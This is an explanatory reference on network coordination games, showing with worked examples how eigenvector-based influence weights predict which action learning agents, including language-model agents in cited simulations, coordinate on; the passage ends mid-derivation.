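# Whose initial preferences decide what a network of learning agents coordinates on

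## Coordination on a network and the question of who decides the outcome

In a coordination game, people or software agents do better by making the same choice as those they deal with, whatever that choice is. For example, co-authors gain by agreeing on British or American spelling, though neither is better in itself. When each agent deals with only some of the others, the pattern of who deals with whom forms a network, and the game is called a network coordination game. Researchers use such games to study how social norms, new technologies and conventions among AI agents take hold.

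These games have more than one possible outcome. When agents start out nearly undecided, they often come to agree on one action, and their slight initial preferences determine which one. Guo (2023), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games*, showed how to calculate the weight of each agent's initial preference when agents learn from their payoffs as they play. Some agents' preferences carry more weight than others', and the weights together form an eigenvector.

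### The game and the network

Agents choose between two actions, C and D. When two neighbours play, each earns h if their actions match and l if they do not, with h larger than l.

| | Neighbour plays C | Neighbour plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays C | h | l |
| Agent plays D | l | h |

The table treats C and D alike, so neither action has a built-in advantage. If the group favours one, the reason must be the agents' starting preferences, how they learn or their places in the network.

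Each agent plays this game with each of its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. Suppose an agent has d neighbours and m of them play D. Playing D gives it mh + (d − m)l, and playing C gives it ml + (d − m)h. The difference is (2m − d)(h − l), so D gives the higher payoff exactly when more than half of the neighbours play D.

The adjacency matrix G records the network. It is a table with one row and one column per agent, and the entry in row i and column j is 1 if agents i and j are neighbours and 0 if they are not. An agent's degree is its number of neighbours, which is the sum of its row. For example, in a star of three agents, agent 0 is in the centre and agents 1 and 2 are each linked only to agent 0. The rows of G are then (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and the degrees are 2, 1 and 1.

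Everyone playing C and everyone playing D are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own action. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) explains that larger networks can also have equilibria in which a close-knit group plays one action while the rest of the network plays the other. With symmetric payoffs, such a split is an equilibrium if every agent has at least half of its links inside its own group. Two triangles joined by a single link meet this condition, so one triangle can stay on C and the other on D.

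An agent's lean, q, is how much more the agent is drawn to D than to C. A positive lean means the agent favours D, a negative lean means it favours C, and zero means it is indifferent. The initial lean, q(0), is the lean before any play. A learning rule determines how the agent acts on its lean and how the lean changes as payoffs come in. The long-run outcome is the pattern on which the agents' leans settle. Guo proves that they settle from almost every starting point rather than cycling forever. The population has coordinated on D if every lean ends up positive, and on C if every lean ends up negative.

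### Why a head count can mislead

Two simple ways to predict which action the agents will coordinate on can fail with only three agents. The first picks the action with more initial supporters. The second, which is slightly better, averages the agents' initial preferences, so that strong preferences count for more than weak ones.

Guo gives an example on the star just described. The initial leans are 0.1 for the centre, 0.1 for agent 1 and −0.18 for agent 2. Two of the three agents favour D and the average lean is slightly positive, so forecasts based on the majority and on the average both give D. In the full learning dynamics, however, all three agents end up favouring C. Agent 2 forgets half as fast as the others and acts on its lean twice as sharply. Guo's weights are 0.32 for the centre, 0.15 for agent 1 and 0.53 for agent 2. The weighted sum of the leans is about −0.05, which correctly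 predicts C.

Agents 0 and 1 in this example learn in exactly the same way. Agent 0, the centre, still has about twice the weight of agent 1, because it has two neighbours and agent 1 has only one.

Agents can have unequal influence even when no network limits who talks to whom. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed 12 copies of a larger language model with 12 copies of a smaller one from the same family and let any agent talk to any other. Each model began with its own meaningless label. The larger model's label became the shared one in 67% to 83% of trials, depending on the family.

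### Fixed points and stability

A system that is exactly at a fixed point stays there. Whether the point matters in practice depends on what happens after a small disturbance. Shocklab's *Fixed Points and Trajectories* compares an unstable fixed point to a ball balanced on a hilltop and a stable one to a ball at the bottom of a valley.

In the simplest case, a single lean q changes at the rate q − q³. The rate is zero at q = −1, q = 0 and q = 1, so these are the fixed points. Just above zero the rate is positive and the lean grows; just below zero it is negative and the lean falls further, so zero is unstable. Near 1 and −1 the rate pushes the lean back, so both are stable. The slope of the rate also determines stability, with a positive slope meaning unstable and a negative slope meaning stable. Here the slope is 1 − 3q², which is +1 at zero and −2 at the other two points.

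This toy equation has the same structure as the coordination problem. Zero is the indifference point, and the two stable points are agreement on D and agreement on C. A lean that starts at 0.01 ends at 1, and one that starts at −0.01 ends at −1, so with a single variable, the sign of the starting value determines the outcome. With many agents, some starting leans are positive and others negative, so we need to find the one combination of them whose sign determines the outcome.

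### Left and right eigenvectors

Near the indifference point, each agent's lean changes at a rate very nearly equal to a weighted sum of all the agents' leans. The weights form a matrix called the Jacobian, J. Its entry in row i and column j is how much each unit of agent j's lean adds to the rate at which agent i's lean changes.

Take two agents who are each other's only neighbour, and suppose that

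- agent 1's lean changes at the rate −q₁ + 4q₂
- agent 2's lean changes at the rate q₁ − q₂

The rows of J are then (−1, 4) and (1, −1). Each lean fades at rate 1 if nothing sustains it, and agent 1 responds four times as strongly to agent 2 as agent 2 does to agent 1. In Guo's model, these numbers arise if, for instance, h − l is 2, both agents take full account of the payoff the other action would have given, and agent 2 acts on its lean four times as sharply as agent 1.

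A right eigenvector of J is a pattern of leans that J rescales without changing its proportions. The pattern (2, 1) is one, because the first row of J gives −2 + 4 = 2 and the second gives 2 − 1 = 1, so J multiplies the pattern by 1. This multiplier is the eigenvalue, and it is also the growth rate, so leans in the ratio 2 to 1 keep that ratio while both grow as e^t. The other right eigenvector, (2, −1), has eigenvalue −3 and describes disagreement between the two agents, which decays as e^(−3t).

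A left eigenvector, as defined in *Eigenvectors and diagonalization* (Boyd, 2012), multiplies the matrix from the left, so it combines the rows of J instead of the columns. For the eigenvalue 1 it is (1, 2), which gives the weighted sum s = q₁ + 2q₂. The rate of change of s is (−q₁ + 4q₂) + 2(q₁ − q₂), which simplifies to q₁ + 2q₂, or s itself. So s grows as e^t and never changes sign. The starting value of s determines how much of the growing pattern the starting state contains, and everything else about the starting state fades.

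If agent 1 starts at 0.03 and agent 2 at −0.02, one agent favours each option and the average lean is positive, but s is 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01. Agent 1's lean falls below zero at about t = 0.49. By t = 1 the leans are roughly −0.012 and −0.008, and both agents favour C.

In this example, agent 2 has twice agent 1's weight in the left eigenvector, so its initial preference counts twice as much in deciding the outcome. Agent 1's entry in the right eigenvector is twice agent 2's, so it moves twice as far. Ranking the agents by how far they move would therefore put agent 1 first, even though agent 2 has more influence on the outcome.

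Leans cannot grow as e^t forever, and the approximation breaks down once they are large. It still predicts the sign of the outcome correctly if the agents start close enough to indifference, because all the leans have the same sign by the time it fails. Guo shows that the full system then reaches agreement on the corresponding action.

The idea predates its use in learning games. Klemm, Serrano and colleagues (2010), in *A measure of individual role in collective dynamics*, called a node's left-eigenvector weight its dynamical influence. They studied systems whose largest eigenvalue is zero, where the weighted sum of the nodes' states stays constant instead of growing, and the long-run state depends on the initial state only through that sum. *Analysis of relative influence of nodes in directed networks* (2009) lists other settings where an equivalent measure appears, including the chance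 that a new type introduced at one node takes over a network, and the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions.

### Eigenvector centrality

Degree is a crude measure of position because it ignores who the neighbours are. Eigenvector centrality gives each agent a score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so an agent scores high if its neighbours do. The scores satisfy Gx = ρ(G)x, where x is the list of scores and ρ(G) is the largest eigenvalue of G. Because links run in both directions, G is symmetric and its left and right eigenvectors are the same.

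On a line of three agents, the centrality scores are 1, √2 and 1. Each end agent's only neighbour is the middle agent, whose score of √2 is √2 times the end agent's own. The middle agent's two neighbours have a total score of 2, which is also √2 times its own. This ratio is ρ(G), so ρ(G) = √2, or about 1.41. The middle agent has twice the degree of an end agent but only about 1.41 times the centrality.

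This score equals the influence weight in the special case where all agents forget at the same rate, act on their leans equally sharply and take full account of forgone payoffs. Guo's Jacobian is then a multiple of G plus a constant on the diagonal, so it has the same eigenvectors as G. In this case, the agents' positions alone can lead the group to go against the majority's initial preference. For example, if the agents on the line have initial leans of 0.008, −0.013 and 0.008, two of the three favour D and the average is positive, but the weighted sum is 0.016 − 0.0184, which is negative. The group therefore goes to C, provided the indifference point is unstable.

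### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The left eigenvector shows whose *starting lean* decides the first outcome, which is one of several things "the most influence" can mean. A starting lean enters only at the beginning, and experience can then gradually erase or reverse it.

Another question is whose *permanent bias* shifts the outcome. Such a bias acts at every moment, so in the one-variable equation it is a constant added to the rate. Adding 0.1 to q − q³ moves the unstable point from 0 to about −0.1, so a lean that starts at −0.05 ends up positive. Experiments that pay people to prefer one result study this kind of bias. *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (Kearns, Judd and colleagues, 2009) describes 36 students who each chose red or blue and earned money only if all of them agreed within a minute. In 27 runs, a minority of 6, 9 or 14 students held the best-connected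 positions and earned more from one colour, while everyone else earned more from the other. The group agreed in 24 of these runs, always on the minority's colour. But the pay difference lasted for the whole run, so the result does not show what a temporary initial preference would have done.

A third question is who can overturn a settled outcome. At q = 1 the slope is −2, so small pushes die out and only a large or lasting one can bring the lean back past zero. Researchers usually measure this by adding committed agents, which never learn and always play one action, and counting how many are needed to overturn the outcome. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with behaviour taken from language models. The median share of committed agents needed was 3% when they held the best-connected positions in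 a very uneven network, and 35% when they held the least connected. These shares can't be derived from the influence weights, which describe the system at indifference, because a settled population has a different Jacobian.

### The steps of the measurement

For starting leans, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Write down the network as G, the payoffs h and l, and the learning rule with each agent's parameters.
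2. Locate the indifference point. With symmetric actions it is the state in which every lean is zero.
3. Compute the Jacobian J at that point.
4. Find the largest eigenvalue of J. If it is negative, small leans fade back to indifference and nobody's starting lean decides anything.
5. If it is positive, compute the right eigenvector and check that all its entries have the same sign, so that the growing pattern is one of agreement. Scale it so that they are positive.
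6. Compute the left eigenvector for the same eigenvalue, with its sign chosen so that its entries are positive too, and scale them to add up to one. These are the influence weights.
7. Multiply each agent's initial lean by its weight and add up the results. A positive sum predicts D and a negative sum predicts C; a sum very close to zero is no basis for a prediction.
8. Run the full learning dynamics from the same initial leans and compare the outcome with the prediction.

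## Choosing and writing down the learning rule

The Jacobian describes how agents' leans respond to one another, so it depends on how the agents learn. For example, agents who average or copy their neighbours' behaviour have a different Jacobian from agents who learn from payoffs. Guo adapts a payoff-based rule called experience-weighted attraction learning. Camerer and Ho (1999) proposed this rule in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* to describe how people learn in laboratory games. It includes two older rules, reinforcement learning and belief-based learning, as special cases.

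### Attractions and choices

Each agent keeps a running score, called an attraction, for each action. Its lean q is the attraction of D minus the attraction of C. The agent plays D with frequency

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λq))

Economists call this the logit rule. The decision accuracy λ determines how consistently the agent acts on its lean. With a lean of 1, an agent plays D half the time if λ is 0, 73% of the time if λ is 1, and 98% of the time if λ is 4.

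Attractions fade at the forgetting rate ψ and change with payoffs. The agent credits the action it played with its full payoff, and the other action with a fraction η of the payoff that action would have given.

Suppose an agent plays C and its two neighbours play D. With h = 2 and l = −1, the agent gets −2 from C and would have got 4 from D. Ignoring fading, the attraction of C falls by 2 and the attraction of D rises by 4η. The lean therefore rises by 2 if η is 0, 4 if η is 0.5 and 6 if η is 1.

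### From the update to an equation for the lean

Guo derives the equation from a short time step of length Δ. During the step, the agent plays D with frequency p and C with frequency 1 − p. Write U_D for what D pays against all the neighbours together, and U_C for what C pays. The attraction of D then changes as follows:

new attraction = e^(−ψΔ) × old attraction + [p + η(1 − p)] × U_D × Δ

The bracket is the credit that D receives: full credit for the share of time p in which the agent plays D, and a fraction η for the rest. Now subtract the old attraction from both sides, divide by Δ and let Δ shrink to zero. Since (e^(−ψΔ) − 1)/Δ tends to −ψ, the result is

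rate of change = −ψ × attraction + [p + η(1 − p)] × U_D

The equation for C has the same form, with U_C as the payoff and (1 − p) + ηp as the credit. Subtracting it from the equation for D gives the rate at which the lean changes:

dq/dt = −ψq + [p + η(1 − p)]U_D − [(1 − p) + ηp]U_C

With symmetric payoffs, we can rearrange this into a more readable form. Let d be the agent's number of neighbours and m the sum of their frequencies of playing D. As before, U_D − U_C is (2m − d)(h − l), and U_D + U_C is d(h + l). The two brackets add up to 1 + η and differ by (1 − η)(2p − 1). Therefore

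dq/dt = −ψq + ½(1 + η)(h − l)(2m − d) + ½(1 − η)(h + l)d(2p − 1)

- **Forgetting**, −ψq, pulls the lean back towards zero.
- **The neighbours' pull**, ½(1 + η)(h − l)(2m − d), moves the lean towards the action that the neighbours play more. Each neighbour contributes 2p − 1, calculated from its own p, which runs from −1 if it always plays C to 1 if it always plays D.
- **Habit**, ½(1 − η)(h + l)d(2p − 1), comes from the agent's own behaviour. An agent that plays D more often gives D more credit. If h + l is positive, this strengthens whatever the agent already does; if h + l is negative, it pushes the agent back towards indifference.

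In the three-agent star from the previous section, Guo sets h = 2, l = −1 and η = 0.5 for everyone. The centre and agent 1 have ψ = 1 and λ = 0.5, while agent 2 has ψ = 0.5 and λ = 1. At the initial leans of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.18, forgetting changes the centre's lean at a rate of −0.100, the neighbours' pull at −0.146 and habit at +0.012. The total is about −0.23, so the centre immediately starts moving towards C. Agent 2 outweighs agent 1 in the neighbours' pull because its lean is stronger and it acts on that lean more sharply.

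### Belief-based and reinforcement learning

When η is 1, the habit term disappears and both brackets equal 1. Each attraction is then the total of what the action would have earned at every past moment, with older payoffs faded, plus what remains of the initial attraction. Because payoffs depend only on how often the neighbours play each action, the total is proportional to what the action would earn against the neighbours' average past play, with recent play counting for more. An agent that follows these totals acts on a belief about its neighbours. This is called belief-based learning, or weighted fictitious play when memory fades. Camerer and Ho's version averages past payoffs instead of adding them up, but Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) note in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* that rescaling λ makes the two equivalent.

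When η is 0, the attraction of D grows at the rate pU_D and the attraction of C at the rate (1 − p)U_C. This is reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from the actions it takes. An agent that almost never plays D learns almost nothing about D, even if D would have given a high payoff.

For any η below 1, the zero point of the payoff scale matters. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged but makes h + l larger, which strengthens habit. An agent that earns 9 for failing to match and 12 for matching still finds its failures rewarding. Guo suggests subtracting the agent's aspiration level, the payoff it regards as neither good nor bad, from all payoffs, so that this level becomes zero. When η equals 1, the zero point has no effect because only the difference h − l enters the equation.

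Researchers differ on whether reinforcement learning remains distinct from belief-based learning once agents play frequencies. Pangallo and colleagues set η to 1 in this case, because an agent that mixes its actions plays both of them in every period. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) likewise treats belief-based learning as the limit of reinforcement learning when players sample every action at each step. Guo keeps the two rules separate by crediting each action in proportion to how often the agent plays it. They disagree about whether agents score an action by its total earnings or by its average earnings per play. An agent that plays D a fifth of the time but scores it by the average learns as much about D as about C, so it behaves like a belief-based learner.

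### Why the leans settle down

A neighbour's lean affects an agent only through the neighbours' pull. When a neighbour's lean rises, that neighbour plays D more often, which pushes the agent's lean up because h is larger than l. A rise in one agent's lean therefore never directly lowers another's. Mathematicians call such a system cooperative, whether or not the agents are helpful.

Cooperative systems preserve order. If every agent's lean towards D starts at least as high in copy A of a network as in copy B, it stays at least as high. For an agent in B to overtake its counterpart in A, their leans must first become equal. At that moment, forgetting and habit have the same effect on both agents, and the neighbours in A lean at least as far towards D as those in B. The lean in A therefore moves towards D at least as fast, so the agent in B cannot overtake its counterpart.

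So if all the leans are rising at some moment, they keep rising. They cannot rise without limit, because payoffs are finite and forgetting grows with the lean, so they approach a fixed point. By the same argument, if all the leans are falling, they keep falling toward a fixed point.

The proof is harder when some leans are rising and others falling. Guo uses Morris Hirsch's 1985 theorem, which applies to cooperative systems whose states stay within limits and where every agent influences every other, directly or through other agents. A connected network meets this last condition. The leans then converge to a fixed point from almost every start. The exceptions have zero volume, so a start drawn at random has zero probability of being one. This rules out lasting cycles and chaos in practice, but the network can still end up split between C and D at the fixed point.

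The result depends on the game as well as the learning rule. In matching pennies, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so when the first leans more towards heads, the second leans less towards it. Pangallo and colleagues used the same family of learning rules and found cycles and chaos in games of this type. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) reports both in larger two-player games with randomly drawn payoffs.

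It also depends on agents adjusting gradually. Suppose two neighbours start on different actions and always switch to what the other just played. If they move at the same time, they swap actions forever and never match, although both would do better by matching. Software agents that update in large simultaneous steps can behave like this, so the differential equation is a poor guide to their behaviour.

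### What the simplifications leave out

Real agents choose C or D each time, whereas agents in the equation play both at once in fixed proportions. Pangallo and colleagues justify this by assuming that players meet many times between updates, so their actual choices match these proportions. In some settings, a proportion can also stand for the extent of a behaviour, such as how altruistic someone is. Guo cites simulations in which the equation approximated random play well in most cases.

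The equation is harder to apply when agents start near indifference, however. In the star example, the centre initially plays D 51% of the time. If it played D while both neighbours played C, and gave that one round full weight, its lean would fall by 4, or forty times its initial value. Luck in the opening rounds could easily outweigh everyone's initial leans. The equation therefore suits agents that learn slowly or play many times between updates.

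Guo also leaves out the original model's experience variable, N. In each round, N becomes ρN + 1, where ρ is the share of past experience that the agent retains. The agent divides new payoffs by N, so they change its attractions less as N grows. If ρ is below 1, N settles at 1/(1 − ρ), and Pangallo and colleagues find that this often takes only two or three rounds. Guo's rule is equivalent to starting after N has settled. The rule therefore excludes standard fictitious play, in which ρ is 1 and each new round counts for less than the one before.

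Fixing N has another drawback, because N can affect an agent's influence. In the original model, the starting value of N sets how much past experience an initial attraction is worth. Two agents can therefore have the same initial preference but hold it with different firmness, and the firmer agent's preference should last longer and have more influence on the outcome. With N fixed, only differences in ψ, λ and η can make one agent firmer than another.

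### Fitting the rule to human play

Programmers who write their own agents already know the learning rule. For people and language models, researchers have to estimate it from records of play. *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data* (Ichimura and Bracht, 2001) recommends maximum likelihood.

1. Choose trial values for the parameters.
2. Go through the record round by round and calculate each player's attractions from what has happened so far.
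3. Note the probability that the rule gives to the action the player actually takes next.
4. Multiply these probabilities over all players and rounds. The product is the likelihood.
5. Search for the parameter values that make it largest.

Camerer and Ho estimated their model on part of three sets of experimental data and used it to predict the rest. Their estimates of η were mostly around 0.5, about midway between reinforcement and belief-based learning. Players kept roughly 80% to 100% of an attraction from one round to the next, which corresponds to a ψ between 0 and 0.22 per round. The combined model generally did better than either special case, but belief-based models did better in some games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

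The earlier working paper, *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), shows why testing on new data matters. Reinforcement models often fitted the estimation data better than belief-based models did, but predicted the remaining data worse.

These estimates describe a single representative player, whereas influence weights depend on how agents differ. Camerer and Ho (1998) allowed for such differences in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Coordination Games* and found that players did vary. But estimating separate parameters for each player requires much more data, and critics already thought the original model had too many parameters. *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* addresses this criticism by fixing some parameters and calculating others from the player's experience. A player's rule can then shift from belief-based towards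 reinforcement learning as play settles. The parameter values early in play matter most for influence, because that is when initial preferences have their effect.

Some parameters are hard to estimate even from a long record. If λ is zero, choices are random and contain no information about η or ψ. If λ is small, it may be possible to estimate the product of λ and η but not η itself. James and Reagle studied such problems in *Recoverability of parameters from learning models*, using simulated bidders whose true parameters they knew. Anyone fitting a learning rule can run a similar simulation before trusting the estimates.

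Initial leans are even harder to estimate, because their effect fades so that later rounds carry almost no information about them. Ichimura and Bracht simulated one pair of reinforcement learners who kept 20% of their attractions each round, then tried to estimate the initial attraction multiplied by λ, whose true value was zero. Across repeated simulations, the estimates had a standard deviation of 225 with 50 rounds of data, and still 76 with 500 rounds. Adding pairs helped far more than adding rounds, but pooling pairs assumes that all players start with the same attractions. To study whose initial lean matters, researchers need to set each agent's lean themselves or measure it before play begins.

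### Which rule fits language models

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, compared how well fictitious play and reinforcement learning describe a language model's choices. They ran 432 simulations, each with 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on a network where every agent had three neighbours. In each round, two neighbours each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points each if the letters matched and lost 50 each if not. Every agent saw a record of its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions.

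For fictitious play, a letter's score is 100b − 50(1 − b), where b is the share of remembered interactions in which the partner chose that letter. For reinforcement learning, the score is the average payoff the agent remembers getting from that letter, or zero if the agent has not tried it. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert turned both sets of scores into probabilities with the logit rule and estimated λ separately for each run.

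An example history from their study shows how the rules differ. The agent chose M while its partner chose Y, then both chose P, and then the agent chose P while its partner chose J. The scores are as follows.

| Letter | Fictitious play | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 25 |
| J or Y | 0 | 0 |
| M | −50 | −50 |
| Any other letter | −50 | 0 |

Fictitious play favours P, J and Y equally, because partners have used each once. Reinforcement learning favours only P. It ranks J and Y no higher than letters nobody has played, because the agent has not tried them itself.

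Fictitious play had the higher likelihood at all three memory lengths, with the largest advantage when agents remembered only two interactions. Both rules predicted choices far better than chance, and after the early rounds they were about equally accurate. But Mehdizadeh and Hilbert counted a prediction as correct if the model chose any of the letters tied for the rule's top score. In the example, fictitious play would be right if the model chose P, J or Y. Likelihood is a stricter test because it depends on how much probability each rule gave to the chosen letter. Reinforcement learning did worse on that measure because it gave too much probability to a single letter.

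To see whether other models choose similarly, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded histories to two more models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%, compared with 10% expected by chance. The histories came from rounds 100 to 200, when most groups had not yet reached full agreement.

An η close to 1 is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for language-model agents in a similar setting. The evidence is limited because the comparison covered only the two extremes and did not estimate η. The reinforcement rule also used average payoffs per play, whereas Guo's version with η = 0 uses total payoffs. Finally, the prompt told the model to choose the letter most likely to succeed, given a history that included its partners' choices. This is close to asking for belief-based learning, so a different prompt could produce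 a different η.

Memory length also has to be translated into a forgetting rate, ψ. An agent with a five-interaction memory weights the last five interactions equally and ignores earlier ones, while ψ makes memories fade gradually. A ψ of about 0.41 per interaction gives remembered interactions the same average age as a window of five, so it is a sensible first value to try.

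## Computing the influence of each agent

Guo's equation for the lean is nonlinear because an agent's choices are an S-shaped function of its lean. When an agent is nearly indifferent, the curve is almost straight, so the entries of the Jacobian are constants determined by the network, the payoffs and the agents' parameters.

### The Jacobian at indifference

With a subscript for each agent, the equation from the previous section is

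dq_i/dt = −ψ_i q_i + ½(1 + η_i)(h − l) × [sum over neighbours j of (2p_j − 1)] + ½(1 − η_i)(h + l) d_i (2p_i − 1)

The S-shaped curve enters only through 2p − 1, in the neighbours' pull and in habit. At a lean of zero, p is ½ and the logit rule has slope λ/4, so a small lean q moves p to about ½ + λq/4 and makes 2p − 1 about λq/2. Putting this into the equation and collecting the coefficient of each lean gives the entries of J:

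J_ii = −ψ_i + (1 − η_i) d_i (h + l) λ_i / 4

J_ij = G_ij (1 + η_i)(h − l) λ_j / 4, for two different agents i and j

Forgetting makes the diagonal entry J_ii negative, and habit offsets some of this if h + l is positive. The entry J_ij is zero unless i and j are neighbours. It contains j's decision accuracy, because i sees only what j does and an inaccurate agent's behaviour barely reflects its lean. It also contains i's weight on forgone payoffs, because i learns more from its neighbours' choices if it considers the payoffs of both its own actions. J is therefore usually asymmetric, even though every link runs both ways.

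For Guo's three-agent star, with the parameters given in the previous section, the formulas give the following matrix.

| Effect on the lean of | from agent 0 | from agent 1 | from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 0 (centre) | −0.875 | 0.5625 | 1.125 |
| Agent 1 | 0.5625 | −0.9375 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.5625 | 0 | −0.375 |

The centre responds twice as strongly to agent 2 as to agent 1, because agent 2 acts on its lean twice as sharply. At the starting leans of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.18, the top row gives a rate of −0.0875 + 0.05625 − 0.2025, or about −0.23, which matches the result of the full equation in the previous section.

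The error in the straight-line approximation depends on λq, the lean multiplied by the accuracy. The approximation overstates 2p − 1 by about 0.3% when λq is 0.18, the largest value at the start of this example, by 8% when λq is 1, and by 31% when λq is 2.

### When small leans grow

Initial leans have a lasting effect only if the leading eigenvalue κ, the growth rate of the fastest-growing pattern, is positive.

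For belief-based learners who all share the same ψ and λ, the habit term vanishes and J is −ψ times the identity matrix plus λ(h − l)/2 times G. Its leading eigenvalue is therefore

κ = −ψ + λ(h − l)ρ(G)/2

and the indifference point is unstable exactly when

ρ(G) > 2ψ / (λ(h − l))

Agents who are forgetful or inaccurate, or who gain little from matching, need a more densely connected network before their leans can grow. For example, suppose ψ is 1 and h − l is 3. On a line of three agents, ρ(G) is about 1.41 and leans grow if λ is above 0.47. On a ring, ρ(G) is 2 and the threshold falls to 0.33. If ten agents are all neighbours of one another, ρ(G) is 9 and a λ of 0.075 is enough.

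The same threshold appears in models of opinion formation without a game. *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity* (Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard, 2020) models agents whose opinions fade at a fixed rate, called resistance, while their neighbours' opinions exert a pull that levels off. A parameter called attention multiplies this pull. When all agents have the same parameters and cooperate, the neutral state becomes unstable once attention exceeds the resistance divided by a quantity that grows with the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. Resistance corresponds to ψ, and attention times the strength of the pull corresponds to λ(h − l)/2. *Behavior of Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics over Large Networks* (Xing, Bizyaeva and Johansson, 2026) gives the result for any connected undirected network and adds that new equilibria in which all opinions have the same sign emerge just above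 the threshold.

When η is below 1, habit also affects the threshold, and h and l affect it separately. If all agents are identical and each has d neighbours, the condition becomes λd(h − ηl)/2 > ψ. On a ring with h = 2, l = −1 and ψ = 1, reinforcement learners need a λ above 0.5 to meet this condition, compared with 0.33 for belief-based learners.

If agents differ, there is usually no such formula, and κ has to be computed from the whole matrix. A single agent can then determine whether the group coordinates or stays undecided. In the star, κ is about 0.31 because agent 2 has a longer memory and makes sharper choices. If agent 2 had the same parameters as the other two agents, κ would be about −0.11 and any small leans would fade.

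Below the threshold, large leans usually fade too. If h + l is not negative, the true pull and habit are never stronger than their straight-line versions, because the S-shaped curve flattens as leans grow, so leans that die out in the straight-line version also die out in the true one.

### Why the growing pattern is one of agreement

When κ is positive, some pattern of leans grows. If that pattern mixed positive and negative leans, the group would move towards a split, and the weighted sum would not predict which action wins. Guo rules this out by assuming that all entries of the response vector v, the leading right eigenvector, are positive. This assumption always holds on a connected network, by the Perron–Frobenius theorem.

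The theorem covers matrices with no negative entries whose positive entries connect every row to every other, directly or through intermediate rows. Such a matrix has a positive eigenvalue that no other eigenvalue exceeds in absolute value. The left and right eigenvectors for this eigenvalue are unique up to scaling, and all their entries are positive. No other eigenvalue has an eigenvector whose entries are all positive.

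J can have negative entries on its diagonal, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Adding a large enough constant s to every diagonal entry makes them all positive. This adds s to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, because (J + sI)x = Jx + sx for any vector x, where I is the identity matrix. The off-diagonal entries are positive for every pair of neighbours, since h exceeds l and every λ is above zero, and a connected network provides the paths between rows. The theorem therefore applies to the shifted matrix. Subtracting s again shows that the leading eigenvalue of J is real and that u and v have only positive entries.

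This explains why Guo found a positive response vector in all 100,000 simulated networks. It also changes the purpose of the sign check in the steps at the start of this reference, because a leading eigenvector with mixed signs points to a disconnected network or a programming error.

Fontan and Altafini (2017), in *Multiequilibria analysis for a class of collective decision-making networked systems*, quote a corollary of the theorem that places the leading eigenvalue between the smallest and largest row sums. With the same shift, this also holds for J. Small leans must therefore fade if every row of J has a negative sum, and grow if every row has a positive sum. The star's row sums are 0.81, −0.38 and 0.19, so the corollary does not determine whether small leans fade or grow there.

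### Solving for the weights

The influence vector u satisfies one equation for each agent:

κu_i = sum over all agents j of u_j J_ji

J_ji is the effect of agent i on agent j, so the sum runs down column i of the matrix and covers agent i's effects on all agents. The equation printed in Guo's paper mistakenly has κ on the other side, multiplying the sum, but the weights Guo reports satisfy the version above.

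Moving the agent's own term to the left and dividing gives a form that is easier to interpret:

u_i = [sum over neighbours j of u_j J_ji] / (κ − J_ii)

An agent has a large weight if influential neighbours respond strongly to it, which makes the numerator large, or if its own lean lasts, which makes the denominator small. The denominator is always positive because the weights and the numerator are positive. Changing one agent's parameters can also change κ and every other agent's weight, so the full effect of memory, accuracy and attention must be analysed separately.

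For the star, agents 1 and 2 each have only the centre as a neighbour, and their equations are short:

- u₁ = 0.5625u₀ / (κ + 0.9375)
- u₂ = 1.125u₀ / (κ + 0.375)

The centre's equation is (κ + 0.875)u₀ = 0.5625u₁ + 0.5625u₂. Substituting the two expressions and cancelling u₀ leaves an equation for κ alone:

κ + 0.875 = 0.3164 / (κ + 0.9375) + 0.6328 / (κ + 0.375)

For κ above −0.375, the left side rises with κ and the right side falls, so they meet only once, at κ ≈ 0.307. Agent 1's weight is then 0.452 times the centre's and agent 2's is 1.649 times the centre's. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are

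u = (0.32, 0.15, 0.53)

The response vector comes from the rows in the same way. Its equations are κv_i = sum over j of J_ij v_j, and the solution is

v = (1.21, 0.55, 1.00)

Only the ratios between entries in each vector are meaningful. Guo scales v so that the products u_i v_i add up to one, which simplifies the formula for how the leans change over time.

For the starting leans of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.18, the weighted sum is 0.032 + 0.015 − 0.096, or about −0.049. Its negative sign predicts C, even though the unweighted sum is positive.

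### Why the sign of the weighted sum decides the outcome

Guo's Proposition 5 states when this prediction is certain to be right. Suppose the indifference point is unstable. Choose any positive number δ, however small. Then there is a distance ε such that, for every starting point closer to indifference than ε,

- if the weighted sum divided by the size of the starting point is above δ, all agents end up favouring D
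- if it is below −δ, all agents end up favouring C

The size of the starting point is the square root of the sum of the squared leans. Dividing the weighted sum by this size measures how clearly it favors one option, regardless of how strong the leans are. The guarantee doesn't cover starting points whose weighted sum is almost zero relative to their size. A smaller δ covers more of them, but the agents may then have to start closer to indifference.

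The proof follows the leans through two phases. In the first, they are so small that the linear approximation holds. Guo writes the linear solution as a sum of patterns, one for each eigenvalue κ_r of J:

q(t) ≈ sum over r of (u_r · q(0)) e^(κ_r t) v_r

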